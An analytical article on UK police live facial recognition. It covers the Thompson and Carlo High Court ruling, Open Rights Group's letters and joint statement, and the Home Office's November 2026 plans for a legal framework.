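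The handheld trial raises a separate problem because officers choose whose face to photograph, and even perfectly accurate software would not remove any bias in that choice. The mayor first confirmed the trial in February 2026, after questions from Garbett (London Assembly, *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial*, 2026). Big Brother Watch (2026) pointed out that in South Wales, Black and Asian people accounted for almost one in four handheld checks but only 7% of the population. The comparison is rough, because the people officers meet on patrol may differ from the resident population.

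### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence. The system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, officers held him for over 20 minutes and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents. Better software might have told the brothers apart, but the officers should also have recognised the mistake from his documents.

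Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the Met's LFR policy in the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026. ORG was not a party. The claimants argued that the policy, adopted in September 2024, still gave officers too much choice about where, why and against whom to use the cameras. The policy allows three kinds of deployment: at crime hotspots and places where missing people may be, at major events and other sites needing protection, and where intelligence suggests a particular person will appear.

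On 21 April two High Court judges dismissed the claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). They held that the policy's rules on locations, watchlists and senior approval together prevented arbitrary decisions and fixed the faults identified in Bridges. They also rejected the argument that LFR had become materially more intrusive since 2020. They excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence because she had acted as an advocate, and refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered.

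The Met's commissioner called the judgment a significant victory for public safety. It was a defeat for the critics, but on a narrow question. The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use LFR, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concluded that this framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges did not have to rule on ORG's objection in principle.

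The Met's practice also partly supports the losing side. Of its roughly 240 deployments from January to August 2026, 11 were at events and the rest were at "crime hotspots". It recorded none under the third heading, which covers places where a particular person is expected. Using a list of 18,000 people on one high street after another is lawful under the policy, but it is hardly a targeted search.

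The challenge had some effect before it failed. After it began, the Met reviewed its policy, removed broad watchlist categories such as "victims" and "associates" of other people on the list, and paid Thompson a settlement. He said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for an appeal, but no appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### The letter to Nottinghamshire Police

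In July 2026 Nottinghamshire Police announced that it would deploy an LFR van. Sarah Lasoye, by then ORG's Pre-Crime Programme Manager, signed the joint letter of 19 August for ORG. The text, in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Nottinghamshire Police on LFR* (2026), raises six concerns:

1. LFR is not "just another tool", as the force had called it, because it takes a biometric print of everyone who passes.
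2. Law-abiding people do have something to worry about. They may be less willing to protest, see a lawyer or seek medical care if they expect a face scan on the way.
3. The force might use LFR against low-level offences such as anti-social behaviour by young people.
4. It had not properly examined the risks to children or, apparently, consulted children's rights groups.
5. Many local people would probably oppose the cameras.
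6. No specific law governs LFR, so the force should wait at least until Parliament has passed one.

Better accuracy would directly address only one part of this list, which falls under the fourth concern. The groups cited a 14-year-old whom LFR misidentified in Romford, and observers said he was visibly distressed when police stopped him. Fewer false alerts would mean fewer such stops, but they would not help children whom the system identified correctly. The groups had read reports that the force kept a list of troublesome young people that included 11-year-olds.

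It is less clear whether the force would put those children on an LFR watchlist. The Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Police deploy facial recognition technology to help identify criminals* (2026) described a list of people suspected of serious crimes, such as robbery, burglary and sexual offences. The groups relied on press reports that the force would also use LFR against anti-social behaviour. If those reports were right, the objection is strong, because officers already know many of these children and could find them without scanning faces in a city centre.

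The evidence on public opinion is the weakest part of the letter. The groups cited a poll in which a large minority, 48%, opposed scanning on high streets when there was no suspected imminent threat. They also cited opposition to facial recognition in schools, which is a separate issue, and their source was an article whose headline reported majority support for using it in shops. The Met claims that 85% of Londoners back its use of live facial recognition. Answers evidently depend a good deal on whether the pollster mentions safety or scanning.

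As evidence of a chilling effect, the groups cited a 2019 report in which Londoners aged 16 to 24 were the most likely to say they would avoid events with LFR. This is relevant, but the cameras were not yet common, and respondents were predicting their own behaviour. Nobody has shown how many people stay away now.

The groups called reliance on general legislation and common law powers "incompatible with the rule of law" and cited Bridges as proof of the harm. They did not mention that in April, four months earlier, the High Court had upheld the Met's policy under the same general laws. Their claim is too sweeping given that judgment, but the judgment covered only the Met. Nottinghamshire would need a policy that limits its officers as tightly as the Met's does.

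## Does Open Rights Group want a ban or a law, and how has the Home Office answered?

ORG has asked for both. Since 2021 it has signed letters calling for a ban on live facial recognition, and in June 2026 it signed a statement listing conditions under which the police could use the technology. The Home Office is preparing a law, but wants it to support much wider use. So far the Home Office has accepted the demands about oversight more readily than those that would keep the cameras off most streets.

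### Five letters in three years

In August 2021 ORG signed an open letter, coordinated by Privacy International, calling for a ban on police and private use of the technology. In September 2023 it joined a call to stop using it. The demands are similar, but people who want a ban generally think no rules would make LFR acceptable. A stop can end once the rules improve, so it can also attract people who only want better rules.

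ORG signed two letters to the new Labour government in July 2024. Killock signed the one calling on ministers for proper regulation. ORG coordinated the other, which the #SafetyNotSurveillance coalition (2024), a group of 17 organisations, sent to the home secretary on 26 July. That letter's first heading calls for prohibiting "predictive policing" and biometric surveillance systems, but the paragraphs under it cover only predictive policing, which uses data to forecast who will commit crimes or where. They don't specify which biometric systems should be prohibited, and the letter never mentions facial recognition by name.

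In the second half of the letter, ORG asks for a law to govern every police AI system that is not banned. The law would require a public register, independent oversight, written decisions by a human and a clear way to challenge them. ORG was therefore already asking for both a ban and regulation two years before the June statement.

The August 2024 letter to Keir Starmer was more defensive. Its signatories objected to the prime minister's plans to expand facial recognition in response to that summer's riots.

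### The Home Office plans for more

The Home Office went ahead with the expansion, announcing new live facial recognition vans in August 2025. On 4 December 2025, when it opened its consultation on a new law, it said it wanted the police to use facial recognition at "significantly greater scale", The Record reported. By November 2026 it had put £11 million into tripling the number of vans available to forces in England and Wales.

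The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in a written answer, *Police* (Jones, 2025), that the police already had a legal basis for using the technology. She said a new framework would "build public trust and enable the wider, responsible use" of it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, whose reply UK Parliament published, she called the existing rules "complicated, inflexible and difficult to understand".

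The consultation closed on 12 February 2026 with 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Any response from ORG is hard to find, but several allies published theirs. Even Privacy International (2026), which coordinated the 2021 letter calling for a ban, welcomed the plan for a legal framework.

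The allies disagreed on what the framework should look like. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) recommended a model inspired by the EU's AI Act, with listed purposes and independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned against copying the Act, whose safeguards it considered vague or easy to get around. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) would let the police search passport and driving licence photographs as a last resort, with authorisation.

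On 13 May 2026 the government promised a Police Reform Bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for a session of Parliament. The bill would include a framework for police facial recognition, so the groups now had a specific bill to influence.

### What ORG signed in June 2026

Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* has 11 signatories, including ORG, Liberty, JUSTICE and Statewatch, and makes 18 demands. It begins by prohibiting all LFR, then allows the police and specialist agencies such as the National Crime Agency to use it for three purposes:

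1. To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
2. To find an adult whom the police have reasonable grounds to believe committed a serious offence.
3. To search for victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people at high risk.

Nobody else could use live facial recognition. Taken literally, the groups' statement would ban it from shops and end live scanning by councils such as Preston, although they wrote it in response to a bill about the police.

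An offence counts as serious only if it is on a list in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and the suspect could reasonably expect at least four years in prison. The list includes burglary but not shoplifting. Although burgling a house carries a maximum of 14 years, the offence would not count as serious if the burglar would probably get two.

The groups describe their limits as comparable to those in European law. The EU's AI Act prohibits live facial recognition by police in public places with three similar exceptions, and it also requires a judge or independent authority to approve each use. But the groups' statement is stricter than the Act on two points. The Act's four-year test uses the maximum sentence for the offence, while ORG's uses the sentence the suspect is likely to get. For an offence on the EU's list with a ten-year maximum, a suspect likely to get two years would pass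 the European test and fail ORG's. The Act's prohibition also does not apply to shops, which remain under data protection law.

The demand about watchlists would change police practice the most. Officers would need reasonable grounds to believe that each person on the watchlist will be where they put the cameras. They would also have to try less intrusive methods first, such as door-to-door enquiries, unless they were responding to an imminent threat. A senior officer would have to justify the deployment in writing, and a judge or independent body would have to approve it. In an emergency, the police could seek approval afterwards, within 24 hours.

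These conditions suit a known suspect better than a missing person. If officers had good reason to expect a missing teenager at a particular station, they might not need a camera to find her. The exception for threats to life would help in the most urgent cases, but others might meet neither the conditions nor the exception.

For retrospective facial recognition, the statement allows searches only for adults suspected of offences that pass the same two tests. The police could search only lawfully held custody images, and not passport, driving licence or digital ID databases, presumably because passport and licence records cover most adults. On this point JUSTICE signed up to a stricter rule than it had proposed in February.

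The restriction on retrospective searches goes too far in one respect, because it would stop the police from using them to identify victims, such as an abused child in a seized photograph or a murdered man without papers. The groups presumably want to stop the police from investigating victims and witnesses as if they were suspects, but an exception for identifying victims would barely undermine that aim. The statement also has no section on operator-initiated facial recognition, although the mayor of London had confirmed the Met's handheld trial four months earlier.

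### The answer in November

The Home Office replied to the consultation on 4 November 2026. *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promised a statute and an independent oversight body. The table compares the June statement with the government's plans, mainly as described in its 4 November announcement.

| June statement | Government's plan | Result |
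|---|---|---|
| Put the safeguards in the Act, not in codes | An Act and a statutory code for the police | Partly accepted |
| Only police and specialist agencies may use LFR | Powers for other public bodies, and a code for businesses | Rejected in effect |
| Three purposes, with a four-year sentence test | Use must be "intelligence led and proportionate" | Looser so far |
| Grounds to expect each listed person at the location | Officers must believe wanted people "could be present" | Partly accepted, in a much weaker form |
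| Independent approval before each deployment | Not mentioned in the announcement | Unclear |
| No searches of passport or driving licence databases | Not mentioned in the announcement | Unclear |
| A regulator that can inspect, set standards and seek injunctions | A regulator that can enforce standards and seek injunctions | Largely accepted |
| Tests for accuracy and bias | Rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race | Accepted |

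The two unclear rows, on authorisation and the use of other government databases, do not mean that ministers have refused. The consultation asked about both, so ministers have at least considered them.

The difference between "will be present" and "could be present" may matter more than anything else in the table. If officers take a watchlist of 18,000 people, a typical size for London, to any busy street in the city, they can truthfully say that wanted people could be present. Under the June statement, they would need separate grounds for each person on the list. The Home Office's test would let the Met carry on much as it does now, unless the bill's wording is tighter than the announcement's.

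The government has not said how serious an offence must be for police to use LFR. Jones said she would not expect them to use it to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. This does not settle whether they could use it for the many offences that fall between a parking fine and a four-year sentence.

The new regulator is a gain for the groups. It could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, although the Home Office expects this only in extreme cases. That power is much stronger than the ICO's reprimands, which Killock complains about, provided the regulator has the staff and the will to use it.

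Extending the law to other public bodies is harder to judge. It could restrain councils that already scan faces or allow more to start. Use within government also appears to be widening. By the end of October, Home Office documents described using LFR for administrative immigration enforcement, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). None of the three purposes in the June statement would cover routine immigration checks. The3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that mistakes in official records could cause the system to flag the wrong people.

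William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plans, including their extension beyond the police. But his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven areas where he wanted more detail. He asked which safeguards the government would put in the Act and which in the code, how it would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the regulator would have enough money. Webster had watched recent deployments and seen that practice differed between forces, so the wording of the rules is likely to affect what officers do.

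Privacy groups continued to call LFR "an indiscriminate tool", as TechRadar reported. ORG's own reaction, if it published one, attracted little notice.

The bill was still not before Parliament when Webster made his statement on 17 November, and there was no report of its introduction by early December. It may have to compete for time, as Ghazi (2026), in *What is Before Parliament?*, counted 17 government bills already there in September. Ghazi also explained that an unfinished bill normally lapses at the end of the session unless MPs agree to carry it over. Sessions usually last about a year, and this one began in May. Meanwhile, critics can submit written evidence to the Home Affairs Committee's inquiry into police technology, which covers LFR, until 3 February 2027 (*New inquiry*, 2026).

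### Can ORG ask for both?

A group can consistently want a ban and, failing that, strict limits, just as someone who opposes the death penalty can still insist on fair trials for people who face it. The June statement is compatible with this position. It describes its demands as "pragmatic" and as a minimum, and it says many signatories see unacceptable risks to human rights in many contexts. It does not name those signatories, but ORG's earlier letters suggest that ORG is one of them.

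The statement is harder to reconcile with ORG's argument from principle, because a deployment that met every condition would still scan thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. If scanning them is always wrong, a judge's approval does not make it right. If it is wrong only when the benefit is too small, a search for a kidnapped child might justify it, but so might other searches, and the dispute is then over which ones do. ORG can sign the statement as a second-best option without settling this question, but it would have to settle it if ministers accepted all 18 demands and asked for its support.

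That is unlikely, partly because the demands would stop most current police use of facial recognition. Few of the Met's hotspot deployments, with their long watchlists, could have met the June conditions. In practice, the statement is much closer to a ban than the word "safeguards" suggests.

Some opponents of LFR have good reason to distrust any statute, because ministers have said they want one to expand LFR's use. Existing rules have had a similar effect. Webster said the Surveillance Camera Code had "proven to be a platform for LFR use" (reported in O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*). After Bridges, South Wales Police revised its policies and started using the cameras again. The June statement warns ministers against picking only some of its safeguards, because each relies on the others. The government has so far accepted a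 regulator and bias testing, which would make LFR more respectable without necessarily reducing the number of people it scans.

The case for negotiating is that the cameras are spreading anyway, under policies that the police largely wrote for themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* also notes that the High Court repeatedly declined to consider hypothetical uses when it upheld the Met's policy in April. Parliament can set limits in advance, which the court would not do. A campaign that accepts nothing short of a ban could leave ministers to write those limits in consultation with only the police and the industry.

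Scotland is an incomplete test of what happens without a statute. Webster warned that Police Scotland, which wants to use LFR, would have to decide for itself what counts as necessary and proportionate. However, Police Scotland had not deployed LFR by November 2026, while forces in England and Wales, which have more detailed rules, had scanned millions of faces. The lack of a law may make a cautious force hesitate, but the Met used LFR without one.

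The government defends facial recognition by pointing to the people it catches. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The Home Office also wants to use it to supervise registered sex offenders. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used LFR to stop 86 of them and arrested seven for breaching court orders or the rules on notifying the police. Those seven arrests could matter a great deal, and the June statement would probably have prevented them, since its three purposes do not include routine checks on registered offenders. But the other 79 were not arrested for a breach, and the figures do not show how many breaches officers could have found through ordinary visits.

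Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, placed LFR in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA. Bridges and ORG had used the fingerprint comparison to argue against LFR. If the comparison is right, it supports detailed rules in an Act of Parliament, like those for fingerprints and DNA, more than it supports a complete ban or the present arrangements.

ORG was probably right to negotiate. A ban has little chance while the government is buying vans, and a strong presence test or independent approval would protect far more people than another letter asking for a ban. The risk is that even a weak Act would end one of ORG's most effective complaints, that no specific law governs facial recognition.
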